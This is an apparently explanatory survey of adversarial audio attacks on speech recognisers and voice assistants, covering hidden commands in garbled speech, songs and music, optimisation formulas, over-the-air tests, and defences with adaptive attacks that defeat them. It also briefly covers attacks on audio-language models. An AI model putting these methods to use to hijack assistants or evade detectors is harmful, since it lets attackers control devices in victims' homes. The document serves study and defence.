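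Without the filter, Google's recogniser correctly transcribed 41.7% of the garbled recordings. Keeping 80% of the samples reduced this to 7.5%, but also lowered accuracy on normal speech by about 14%, which the researchers considered too much. With 92% of the samples kept, accuracy on normal speech fell by only about 1%, but the recogniser still correctly transcribed 26.6% of the garbled recordings. The researchers called this setting "an attractive sweet spot" and later wrote that such filters could effectively eliminate hidden commands. Their figures don't support that claim, because the 92% setting stopped only about a third of the commands that had worked.

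The last defence was a classifier that separated normal speech from garbled commands. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted measurements. These included the average and spread, over each recording, of the sound's energy, its MFCCs, and how often the waveform crossed zero. The classifier caught 99.8% of the black-box commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones.

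The team trained and tested the classifier on black-box commands made by the same process. When they tried it on 51 white-box commands, it caught only 69.3%. It did better on unfamiliar normal speech, rejecting 0.8% of a separate collection of English accents.

Carlini and colleagues did not claim to have proved any of these defences secure. They warned that an attacker might design commands to survive the filter or pass the classifier, especially if the commands kept more characteristics of ordinary speech. They thought attackers would probably keep an advantage as long as people and machines processed speech differently. Abdullah's team later called classifiers brittle and objected that false alarms would drive users away. They also tested whether voice activity detection, which removes silence and noise before recognition, would discard their garbled commands. A standard detector correctly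 located the speech in all 36 recordings.

### How HVAC evaded the classifiers

In 2021 Yi Wu and colleagues presented an adaptive attack called *HVAC* at AsiaCCS, a computer security conference. They noticed that the classifiers measured each recording as a whole, although the recogniser needs only the parts containing speech. They therefore combined a garbled command with a normal recording of the same command, so that the hybrid's overall measurements were closer to those of ordinary speech. They also altered the hybrid's speed and pitch to keep people from understanding it.

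Averaging a measure over a whole recording can hide garbled sections. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier rejects any recording with an average score above 6, and that garbled sound scores 8 while normal sound scores 2. It rejects a fully garbled recording, but if only half is garbled, the average is 5 and the recording passes. A real classifier combines many measures and their spread, so the attacker has to keep more than one value within the accepted range.

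In over-the-air tests under various conditions, the HVAC commands got past the classifiers 94.1% of the time on average. A defender could measure only the parts that contain speech, or train the classifier on hybrids, but the attacker could then adapt the mixture again. The 99.8% detection rate from 2016 was for commands that were not designed to evade the classifier.

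## Commands mixed into music or speech

People may not understand a garbled command, but the noise can still make them suspicious. An attacker can avoid this by hiding the command in an ordinary recording, such as a song or someone talking, known as the carrier. A program adds a faint perturbation that changes what a speech recogniser transcribes but leaves the recording sounding much the same to people. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example, which is an input changed by optimisation so that a model gives the output the attacker chose.

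### Finding the quietest perturbation

Let $x$ be the carrier, $t$ the text the attacker wants, and $f$ the recogniser. The attacker looks for the quietest perturbation $d$ that produces that text:

$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{dB}_x(d) \quad \text{such that } f(x+d)=t$$

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, measured quietness by comparing the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the carrier:

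$$\mathrm{dB}_x(d) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i |d_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

At −20 decibels the perturbation's peak is a tenth as high as the carrier's, and at −40 it is a hundredth.

Gradient descent cannot solve the problem in this form, because a transcript changes in jumps. Most small changes to the sound leave every letter as it was, so the program cannot tell whether it is getting closer to the attacker's text. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the all-or-nothing condition with a penalty that falls gradually:

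$$\text{minimise } \sum_i d_i^2 + c\,\ell(x+d,\,t) \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{dB}_x(d)\le\tau$$

The sum of squares is the energy of the perturbation, and minimising it keeps the added sound quiet overall. The penalty $\ell$ is high when the recogniser gives the attacker's text a low probability and approaches zero as that probability approaches one. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation quiet and making the recogniser output the attacker's text. The cap $\tau$ limits the perturbation's highest peak. The program starts with a high cap, lowers it each time it finds a perturbation that works, and stops when it cannot find another.

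The penalty depends on how the recogniser produces text. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which divides the sound into 50 frames a second and gives each possible character a probability in each frame. One of the characters is a blank. To get text from a string of characters, the decoder merges repeats and then deletes blanks, so "aab--b" becomes "abb". Many strings produce the same text, and a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up their probabilities:

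$$\ell(x+d,t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \to t}\;\prod_i P_i(\pi_i)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over every string that reduces to $t$, and $P_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability of its character in frame $i$.

Suppose a recording has only two frames and the attacker wants the text "a". In each frame the network gives "a" a probability of 0.3, "b" 0.5 and the blank 0.2. The strings "aa", "a-" and "-a" all reduce to "a", with a total probability of 0.21, so the penalty is 1.56. A small change to the sound then raises "a" to 0.35 in both frames and lowers "b" to 0.45. The most probable text is still "b", but the penalty has fallen to 1.34, so the program can continue changing the sound in the same direction.

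### Results with audio files

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. All 1,000 attempts to make the speech recogniser produce these transcripts succeeded. The added perturbation averaged −31 decibels relative to the recording, which means its peak was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's. It ranged from about −15 to −45 decibels. Each extra character in the target text required a perturbation about 0.1 decibels louder, while longer recordings were easier to attack. The attack also worked on five-second clips of classical music, but it took up to 20,000 steps of optimisation instead of 5,000 and needed a louder perturbation, averaging −20 decibels.

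The researchers also made the perturbation quieter by revising the CTC penalty, which rewards strengthening letters that are already right. If the recogniser outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the original penalty still favours changes that make the "A" more probable. The revised penalty stopped counting a letter once it was the most probable one in its frame, which reduced the average perturbation to −38 decibels. But these examples worked reliably only against a decoder that picks the most probable character in each frame. With beam search, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it.

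An even quieter perturbation, below −45 decibels, could make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing at all. Other attackers aim only to spoil a transcript. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a language model predicts what a speaker will say next so that a program can prepare interfering sound in time. The attack raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, an open recogniser, from about 2% to nearly 36%. Such interference can stop an assistant from recognising what its owner says, but it does not let the attacker control what the assistant does.

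In their 2018 attack on DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner had full access to the model and fed it the audio files directly. None of the examples worked when played over the air. A little random noise, too faint to disrupt normal recordings, also made them fail. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived such noise, but only by making the perturbation about 10 decibels louder.

### Placing the perturbation under the masking threshold

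People may still hear a perturbation with a low peak, because a faint hiss in a pause is easier to hear than a stronger sound beneath a loud chord. Two teams therefore used the carrier's masking threshold to guide the design of their perturbations.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, attacked the open-source recogniser Kaldi. At every step of the optimisation, their program multiplies the proposed change at each frequency by a factor between zero and one. The factor is small where the perturbation has almost reached the hearing threshold, so most of the changes are made where people are least likely to hear them.

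Applying the threshold strictly made the attack much harder, so the team allowed the perturbation to exceed it by a set tolerance. With 20 decibels of tolerance and 500 steps, an average of 64% of the words in the transcripts were still wrong. The team reduced this to 36% by first finding where in the carrier each sound of the command fit best. The headline success rate of 98% came from speech carriers with a tolerance of 40 decibels and up to 5,000 steps.

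In a soundproofed room, 22 people listened through headphones and typed what they heard. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden text. When they heard the perturbation on its own, they didn't recognise it as speech. In a separate test, listeners who could compare the two versions usually rated the original higher, so many people could hear that something had changed.

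Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to making the perturbation inaudible. They added a second penalty for whatever rises above the threshold:

$$\ell_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{p_d(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

Here $p_d(k)$ is the level of the perturbation in frequency band $k$, $\theta_x(k)$ is the threshold the carrier creates there, and $K$ is the number of bands. If the threshold is 45 decibels, a perturbation at 42 adds nothing to the sum and one at 50 adds five. The program first finds a small perturbation that fools the recogniser. It then removes the cap on peaks and pushes the perturbation below the threshold, giving masking more weight while the attack works and less when it fails.

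Google's Lingvo recogniser transcribed all 1,000 examples as the attackers' chosen sentences, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the original sentences without a mistake. When people heard a single recording, 23% thought the masked examples contained noise, compared with 19% for untouched speech and 66% for examples made by the method of Carlini and Wagner. When people heard an original and a masked example side by side, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

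### Why rooms spoil the perturbation

Both teams supplied files. In a room, the microphone receives the direct sound together with its echoes. If $h_m$ is the strength of the sound that arrives $m$ samples late, the microphone receives

$$y_n = \sum_m h_m\,(x_{n-m}+d_{n-m})$$

Engineers call the list of values $h$ the room impulse response. Suppose the direct sound has strength 1 and a single echo, half as strong, arrives one sample later. A rapidly alternating perturbation of 1, −1, 1, −1 then arrives as 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, because each echo partly cancels the next sample. A slower sound of 1, 1, 1, 1 arrives as 1, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5. The echo therefore weakens the fast part of a perturbation and strengthens the slow part. At 16,000 samples a second, a delay of one sample corresponds to about two centimetres of extra distance, so moving the loudspeaker slightly can change the result.

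The loudspeaker and microphone also weaken some frequencies, and other sounds in the room add noise. Speech can survive much of this because it carries more information than a recogniser needs. The perturbation has no such surplus, because the optimisation removed everything the attack could do without. When Qin and colleagues simulated rooms with echoes, Lingvo still transcribed 31% of ordinary sentences perfectly, but none of their masked examples worked, nor did any made by the earlier method.

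### Optimising over simulated rooms

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's room can optimise for many rooms at once:

$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}_{h}\bigl[\ell(h * (x+d),\,t)\bigr]$$

The asterisk stands for the echo calculation above, and $\mathbb{E}_{h}$ is the average over randomly chosen rooms. Researchers had earlier used the same idea to design a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle.

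Qin and colleagues used this approach on 1,000 simulated rooms and tested the examples in 100 others. The table shows what happened to stealth.

| Adversarial example | Success in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier method of Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 66% |
| Masked | 0% | 23% |
| Optimised for rooms | 63% | 100% |
| Optimised for rooms and masked | 50% | 83% |

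In the tests of the room-optimised examples, only 6% of listeners heard noise in unmodified speech. Masking helped hide the examples a little, but people could usually hear any that were strong enough to survive echoes. Qin and colleagues did not get their examples to work in a real room.

An early attack that did work through a loudspeaker used much shorter target phrases. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people heard each of six examples three times, then chose the hidden phrase from a list. For five of the six, only one or two people chose correctly, although the listeners knew what to listen for. Some described the sound as slightly fuzzy music or birds in the background. Qin and colleagues point out that the attack worked on phrases of two or three words and in one case the perturbation was louder than the carrier.

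In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) optimised audio examples over simulated rooms and tested them in real ones. Their program modelled each room as a box with random dimensions and reverberation, and drew a new one every ten steps. The team made 20 examples for each test and played each example five times. In a laboratory of about eight by seven metres, Kaldi could transcribe at most five of the 20 exactly. When the team also applied hearing thresholds, at most two worked. Without the thresholds, two examples worked in a lecture room, one in a meeting room and one in an office. One example also worked from outside the office, through an open door.

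As *Imperio* argues, an attacker needs only one success and can select the best example from a batch. But the attacker has to select it before entering the victim's home, and an example that works in a test room may fail there. *Imperio* also reports that examples built for rooms in general clearly outperformed those built for the laboratory itself. The general examples produced fewer wrong words, but across speech, music and birdsong, each approach yielded six perfect examples out of 60, so the general ones had no advantage if only an exact command counts.

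More computing power has not removed the difficulty. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) simulated more than 700 rooms, each with a sofa and a curtain, and used all of them at every step. The program also simulated the limited range of loudspeakers and microphones, and shifted the start of the recording at random because the frame boundaries are unknown. Protopopov then played the result through a portable loudspeaker to a laptop.

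The best version produced the exact text in four of ten plays. The version without the simulated equipment succeeded twice, the one without the random shifts succeeded once, and the one without the simulated rooms never succeeded. Listeners still heard the perturbation as noise.

Giving some weight to masking raised the success rate from zero to 40%, although a quieter perturbation should be more fragile. The rate probably rose because the program ran longer. It increased the weight on masking only after the example had succeeded in every simulated room, and the masked version took 11.5 hours to make instead of one hour. Ten plays on one pair of devices are also too few to establish a reliable success rate.

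Over-the-air attacks now extend to audio-language models. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues used noise to trigger actions such as changing a calendar event in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2026). Chen and colleagues developed a related attack called AudioHijack.

### Commands in songs

Songs are convenient carriers for hidden commands because people play them aloud and share them online. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that ran a spoken command through Kaldi and recorded which speech sounds Kaldi's acoustic model detected. The program then altered a song until the model's output included the parts that the decoder needed to produce the command. An attacker can repeat a short command several times in one song, and only one repetition has to succeed.

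The team made more than 200 such songs. All of them worked on Kaldi when supplied as audio files, and 96% worked over the air after the team added a model of loudspeaker and background noise to the optimisation. None of the more than 200 people in a listening study identified a command.

*CommanderSong*'s 96% and *Imperio*'s five successes in 20 come from different tests. Schönherr and colleagues criticise *CommanderSong*'s over-the-air test as limited and unsystematic, and say that the attacker had to adjust the attack to the particular loudspeaker and recording device. *Imperio* used one set of examples for unknown rooms. *CommanderSong* also didn't limit the perturbation by what people can hear. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 15.3 decibels, compared with 21.8 for the best masked examples from Schönherr's 2018 experiments, so it added more than four times as much noise power relative to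 the carrier. Nobody identified a command, which shows that the words were hard to understand, but the songs may still have sounded abnormal.

### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

Most of these attacks require access to the recogniser's internal calculations, which manufacturers keep secret. In 2018 Schönherr and colleagues partly reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi. They did not obtain Amazon's trained model or attack the Echo.

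An attacker can instead develop the attack on an open model and rely on it transferring to the target. Yuan and colleagues reported that their songs also worked on iFLYTEK, a commercial Chinese recogniser. That result was unusual if, as Abdullah and colleagues concluded, gradient-based attacks "almost universally fail to transfer". They noted that attacks on feature extraction depend much less on the model, which helps explain why their own garbled commands had worked on so many recognisers.

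Searching for a quiet perturbation makes it less likely to transfer to other models. The program removes everything that isn't needed for the first model to produce the right text, so the result only just works. Another model with slightly different probabilities may transcribe it differently, and a command with one wrong word may do nothing. An attack on image recognition can often succeed with any wrong label, but a voice attack usually needs a complete phrase.

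*Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) describes earlier attacks as weaker in realistic black-box conditions. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that existing attacks still often transfer poorly. New recogniser designs add to the problem because, as Xie and colleagues point out, a weakness in one generation of recognisers need not exist in the next.

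An attacker who can send recordings to a commercial recogniser can use its answers to train a rough local copy, as Yuxuan Chen, Xuejing Yuan and colleagues did in *Devil's Whisper* (2020). They then optimised their examples against the copy and a more advanced open model together. The copy approximates the target's behaviour, while the open model captures aspects of speech that a small copy misses. An example that fools both is more likely to fool the target. BrainHack's *Devil's Whisper* (2021), a public demonstration built on the team's code, warned that success may also depend on the volume, the loudspeaker, the distance, background noise and even the version of the device.

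*PhantomSound* (2023) uses fewer queries and no song. It plays very brief sounds over the user's own speech to change the words the assistant recognises. Twenty volunteers pretended to talk to their assistants while listening to six of these sounds at several distances. At short range most heard something, but fewer than half found it abnormal. At two metres only 10% did.

Other attackers send no queries to the target. In ZQ-Attack (2024), Fang and colleagues optimise one recording against several open recognisers of different kinds. A recording that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. The target's operator also receives no test recordings that might reveal the attack. Protopopov counts ZQ-Attack among the attacks that have worked over the air, but does not consider it truly imperceptible.

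*EvilHarmony* is a black-box attack that can hide a command in a recording of two people debating. When its developers reported it to the affected manufacturers, Google classed it as a high-impact method of abuse and paid $5,000, while Microsoft rated it low severity.

### Music that people hear without noticing the attack

An adversarial example that works on an unknown model usually needs a strong perturbation, which people are more likely to hear. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two earlier black-box attacks. In a study of KENKU, 46% of participants could identify the hidden commands. In a study of NI-Occam, only 10.78% thought the audio sounded normal.

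In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Xu and colleagues stopped trying to make the perturbation as quiet as possible. They argue that people ignore many sounds they can hear, so an attacker can use a stronger perturbation if it doesn't draw attention. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) had already argued that imperceptibility was the wrong goal. It proposed that an attack should appear normal both to people and at every stage of the software, because software can still detect as abnormal a change that nobody hears.

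The new method first chooses the music. Soft piano leaves gaps in which a small disturbance stands out, while dense electronic music covers a wide range of frequencies almost continuously. The program calculates the masking thresholds of different music segments, compares them with the spectrum of the spoken command, and picks the segment whose thresholds best cover the command. Qin and colleagues had to fit the perturbation to a given carrier, whereas this attacker can choose a carrier that suits the command.

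The program then optimises the perturbation with a two-part loss. An acoustic loss brings the sound closer to the command, so that a recogniser will transcribe it. An attention-dilution loss penalises sharp irregularities, which tend to catch a listener's attention, and so makes the perturbation blend into the music. A penalty on energy alone would not distinguish spiky perturbations from smooth ones. A perturbation with 100 samples of height 1 has the same energy as one with a single sample of height 10 and 99 of zero, but the first may pass as a faint hiss while the second is a click.

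The team played the new examples over the air to Google's Gemini, Amazon's Alexa and ByteDance's Doubao, and reported a 100% success rate. In the comparison, an earlier attack called Occam reached 77.78% and KENKU also reached 100%, so the improvement over KENKU was in stealth. The new examples were similarly successful when the team supplied them as files to five commercial speech-recognition services.

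These results are much better than white-box attacks achieved in real rooms, and they come from tests on current commercial products. How reliable the 100% figure is depends on the number of trials. Occam's 77.78% would match seven successes in nine trials, although larger tests could give the same figure. If the new method succeeded in nine out of nine trials, its true success rate could still be well below 100%. A method that works 72% of the time would do as well in about one of every 20 such tests, and even a 72% success rate would be serious for a speaker that can unlock a door.

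*Hearing Without Noticing?* reports a listening study of 200 people in which 55.6% perceived the over-the-air examples as harmless audio, an improvement of more than 20% over existing methods. Only 10.37% detected speech, compared with more than 43% for the earlier attack.

More than four in ten people still did not accept the examples as ordinary music. The risk of discovery also grows with the number of people in the room. If four people each had an independent 10.37% chance of detecting speech, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 35%. But participants who have to rate a recording listen more closely than a family cooking dinner, so the study probably overstates how many people would notice the attack at home. Only a test on distracted listeners could check the claim in the title directly.

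## Defences that filter or alter the audio

Echoes and faint noise can stop an adversarial example from working while leaving ordinary speech recognisable. A defender can therefore check for an attack by altering the audio slightly and seeing how much the transcript changes.

An assistant can use the altered audio in two ways. It can transcribe both the original and the altered recording, and reject the request if the transcripts differ too much. Requests that pass keep their full recognition accuracy, but some genuine requests will be rejected. Alternatively, the assistant can act on the altered recording alone. This rejects no requests, but the recogniser always works from poorer audio.

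### Ways to alter a recording

In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) tested five alterations, including resampling and filtering. Resampling reduces the recording from 16,000 samples a second to 6,000, then fills in the missing samples by interpolation. This removes everything above 3 kHz, including any part of the perturbation in that range. Filtering weakens the lowest and highest frequencies without removing them completely.

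Quantisation rounds each sample to one of a few levels. WaveGuard used 64 levels, which lie 1,024 units apart on the usual 16-bit scale of 65,536 values, so a perturbation of 100 units changes the rounded value of only about one sample in ten.

The other two alterations rebuild the sound from a compact description of it. Mel inversion reduces the recording to 80 mel bands, discards the phase and estimates a new waveform from what is left. Linear predictive coding describes each sample as a weighted sum of the samples just before it, plus a remainder:

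$$x_n = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k\,x_{n-k} + e_n$$

The weights $a_k$ describe the resonances of the throat and mouth, and $e_n$ is the buzz or hiss that excites them. WaveGuard keeps the weights for each 25-millisecond stretch and replaces $e_n$ with random noise, which makes the voice sound whispered. A perturbation can survive only by changing the weights, which also determine which speech sound the recogniser identifies.

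Compression formats such as MP3, AAC and Opus can also act as filters, because they keep the sounds people are likely to hear and discard much of the rest.

### Comparing transcripts before and after

WaveGuard measures the difference between two transcripts by their character error rate:

$$\mathrm{CER}(a,b)=\frac{\text{edits needed to turn } a \text{ into } b}{\text{length of the longer transcript}}$$

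An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and spaces count as characters. In the table below, the ordinary request is invented, and the two attacks are samples from WaveGuard.

| Recording | Transcript before | Transcript after | Edits | CER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary request | turn off the light | turn of the light | 1 in 18 | 0.06 |
| Masked attack, resampled | hey google | this is no place for you | 19 in 24 | 0.79 |
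| Attack optimised for rooms, quantised | hey google cancel my medical appointment | hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment | 6 in 43 | 0.14 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.3 would accept the ordinary request and catch the masked attack, for which resampling also recovered the speaker's actual words. It would miss the attack optimised for rooms, because an example that can survive echoes can also survive some rounding. A threshold of 0.1 would catch both attacks but allow for few ordinary recognition errors.

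Hussain and colleagues tested the detector on 100 normal recordings and 100 altered ones for each of four attacks. With any of its five alterations, the detector separated the two groups with 95 to 100% accuracy for the three attacks that aimed at a particular phrase. Accuracy was 83 to 92% for the fourth attack, which only garbles the transcript and so leaves a smaller difference to detect. The slowest alteration took about 0.8 seconds, while DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds to transcribe a recording on the same processor.

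The team could catch nearly all the examples from two of the attacks with no false alarms. But a detector that wrongly rejected 3% of requests would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising no false alarms on 100 normal recordings.

In their 2021 survey, Chen and colleagues treat such comparisons as a general class of defence. A defender can vary the input, as WaveGuard does, or give the same input to different recognisers and look for disagreement.

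### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, made a similar check by cutting the recording. Their detector transcribes the first half on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two should agree for ordinary speech. In one of their examples, the full recording gave "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half "then good bye said the raps".

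A recogniser uses the sound before and after each moment to transcribe it, and the attacker has tuned the perturbation to the whole recording, so cutting the recording disrupts the perturbation's effect. A recogniser transcribed one full adversarial example as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but transcribed its first half as "he goes cancer".

The test scored about 0.93 on two collections of speech. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example looks less consistent than a randomly chosen normal recording, so guessing would score 0.5. The test also detected all the *CommanderSong* examples that the team tried. The method leaves the transcript of an accepted request unchanged and needs no retraining, but it adds some recognition work.

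### Building the defence into the attack

These results come from attacks whose designers did not know about the defence. An adaptive attacker includes it in the optimisation. If $g$ is the alteration, $x$ the original recording, $d$ the perturbation and $t$ the attacker's text, the program now tries to reduce two penalties together:

$$\ell(x+d,\,t) + \ell(g(x+d),\,t)$$

An attacker can craft the audio to keep two penalties low, one for how far the recogniser's output on the original audio is from the attacker's text, and one for the same difference on the altered audio. When both are low, the recogniser outputs the attacker's text before and after the alteration, and the detector finds no difference. If the assistant acts only on the altered audio, the attacker can drop the penalty for the original.

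Some alterations block gradient descent. Rounding to steps of 1,024, for example, turns both 3,000 and 3,050 into 3,072, so a small change to the sound appears to have no effect. The attacker's program can get around this by applying the rounding when it checks what the recogniser transcribes, but ignoring it when it works out how to change the sound. If a defence uses random noise, the program can average over several random versions, as other attackers did with simulated rooms.

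Yang and colleagues attacked quantisation, smoothing and resampling in this way and succeeded with 90 to 100% of their examples. Their attack on quantisation needed a loud perturbation, with a peak only about 10 decibels below the recording's. Hussain and colleagues later defeated much coarser quantisation with a perturbation about 37 decibels below the recording. They used the approximation above, whereas Yang's team had built the perturbation out of whole quantisation steps. Much of the defence's apparent strength therefore came from the poor design of the earlier attack.

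The table shows the results of adaptive attacks that Hussain and colleagues ran on all five of their own alterations, with DeepSpeech as the recogniser. A detection accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Alteration | Average peak of perturbation | Relative to recording | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81 | −45 dB | n/a |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 dB | 50% |
| Quantisation | 215 | −37 dB | 50% |
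| Resampling | 342 | −33 dB | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | −29 dB | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29 dB | 95.5% |
| Linear predictive coding, louder attack | 2,167 | −17 dB | 50% |
| Mel inversion, louder attack | 2,461 | −15 dB | 50% |

Filtering offered almost no protection. Under quantisation, the adaptive examples usually changed less than normal speech did. The two methods that rebuild the sound did much better, and the attacker could defeat them only with a perturbation more than 25 times as large as the one needed against an undefended recogniser.

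Hussain and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to make the perturbation clearly audible. They used recordings of speech and judged audibility by comparing the perturbation's level with the background noise of a quiet room. Carlini and Wagner's attack on classical music needed a perturbation of −20 decibels even without a defence, and dense electronic music can mask a louder one. An attacker who can choose the carrier may be able to hide a perturbation of −15 decibels well enough.

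The temporal-dependency test did worse. Yang and colleagues had tested it against several adaptive attacks. Perturbing only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time, and perturbing the halves separately and joining them failed. Optimising the half and the whole together lowered the detector's score to 0.61, but the detector still scored between 0.79 and 0.89 when it cut the recording at a random point. They concluded that the method could resist attackers who knew about it.

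*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a retest by other researchers, who suspected a fault in those attacks. They reasoned that an attacker who can make the perturbation as loud as necessary should always succeed, if only by drowning out the original. Their new attack tried to make the system transcribe the full recording as the attacker's text, and its first quarter, half and three-quarters as the matching beginnings of that text. Every example produced the text and passed the detector. The median peak of the perturbation rose from 41 to 46 units, an increase of one decibel.

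### Forcing the attack to be audible

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, accepted that some adversarial examples would always work and tried to make sure that people could hear them. Schönherr's earlier attack on Kaldi had hidden the perturbation below the masking threshold. Dompteur deletes that part of the sound before recognition. It keeps a frequency component only if its level $S$ exceeds the hearing threshold $H$ by more than a margin $m$:

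$$S > H + m$$

With a margin of zero, the filter removes sounds that a typical listener could not hear. A larger margin also removes faint sounds that people could hear. Dompteur also discards everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

The team then retrained Kaldi on filtered speech so that it would stop relying on inaudible detail. The unmodified version's word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when the team gave it filtered recordings. The retrained version's error rate on filtered speech was 6.10%, and 7.83% with a margin of 14 decibels.

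For the adaptive test, the researchers included both filters in Schönherr's attack and tried to hide "send secret financial report" in 50 recordings of each kind. They tried four optimisation settings and kept the successful example with the quietest perturbation for each recording. The table shows average signal-to-noise ratios for the successful examples, where a higher ratio means a quieter perturbation.

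| System | Successes, speech | Signal-to-noise, speech | Successes, music | Signal-to-noise, music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB | 45 | 23.3 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 | 8.7 dB | 3 | 28.1 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB | 50 | 26.4 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB | 45 | 16.0 dB |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB | 3 | 1.9 dB |

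With a margin of 14 decibels, none of the 50 attacks on speech worked. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 decibels. This adds at least 1.82 percentage points to the word error rate, or about one more mistake in every 55 words.

The paper's claim that surviving attacks become audible is convincing for speech at that setting, because the perturbation is much stronger than the speech meant to hide it. Its headline figure, an average of 24.33 decibels of added noise, is the difference between the 8.7 and −15.6 in the table, so it is based on only two successful examples.

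For music, whether the claim holds depends on the margin. With a margin of zero, the attack worked on all 50 pieces and needed slightly less noise than the unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that changes in the loudness of music inflate this signal-to-noise measure, and say the altered music sounds about as distorted as the altered speech.

They also asked 355 people to rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, a deliberately degraded version and four adversarial examples, one made for ordinary Kaldi and three for Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 decibels. The ratings differed strongly across the six versions, but the main statistical test included the original and the degraded version, so the result doesn't show that listeners could hear the attack at every margin.

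The participants also knew they were judging sound quality and had the original for comparison, unlike a family at home. Dompteur can make an attack noisy, which is a real gain, but the test does not show that the noise would make people suspicious. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a more ambitious goal, which is to force attackers to change the sound so much that people hear the command itself.

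### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to several copies of a recording, transcribes each one and combines the results. If the noise is much stronger than the attacker's perturbation, noisy copies of the original and the adversarial example are hard to tell apart, so the recogniser should transcribe them similarly.

Taking a majority vote is easy when a system chooses between a few labels, but 100 noisy copies of a sentence can produce 100 different transcripts. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, therefore voted on each word separately. If the transcripts are "open the door", "open a door" and "open the floor", the vote produces "open the door". They used 16 copies and retrained the recogniser, DeepSpeech2, on noisy speech.

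After retraining, the word error rate on 100 test recordings rose from 8% to 11% with weak noise and to 14% with stronger noise. Without retraining, it rose to 17% with weak noise and 31% with stronger noise, even though a program cleaned up each noisy copy before recognition.

Olivier and Raj then ran an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. It still got the recogniser to produce nearly all of the target text, but it had to add far more noise. Without a defence, the signal-to-noise ratio was 27 decibels. With the retrained recogniser, it fell to 14 under weak smoothing and to 8 under stronger smoothing, which means roughly 80 times as much noise power as without a defence. MP3 compression, tested for comparison, lowered the ratio only to 16.

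Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that noisy copies of a recording give a transcript with fewer than a chosen number of errors with probability $p$. For any perturbation smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

the probability stays above one half. Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the random noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a perturbation is the square root of its total energy.

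For $p = 0.9$ and the weaker noise, $\sigma = 0.01$, $R$ is about 0.013. If samples run from −1 to 1, this allows an average perturbation of about 0.0001 per sample in a one-second recording of 16,000 samples, or 3 units on the 16-bit scale. Successful attacks on undefended recognisers peak at 40 to 80 units, so the guarantee probably covers few attacks that would otherwise work. Checking the guarantee for a single recording would also take thousands of transcriptions.

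### Cleaning the audio with a diffusion model

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding noise to clean recordings in many small steps and teaching the model to estimate that noise, so that it can remove it again. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used one to build a defence called AudioPure. It first mixes a little random noise $z$ into the suspect recording:

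$$x' = \sqrt{a}\,x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

The value of $a$ starts near 1 and falls with each step. AudioPure normally takes three steps, which are meant to add enough noise to mask the perturbation but not the speech. The diffusion model then works backwards to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation.

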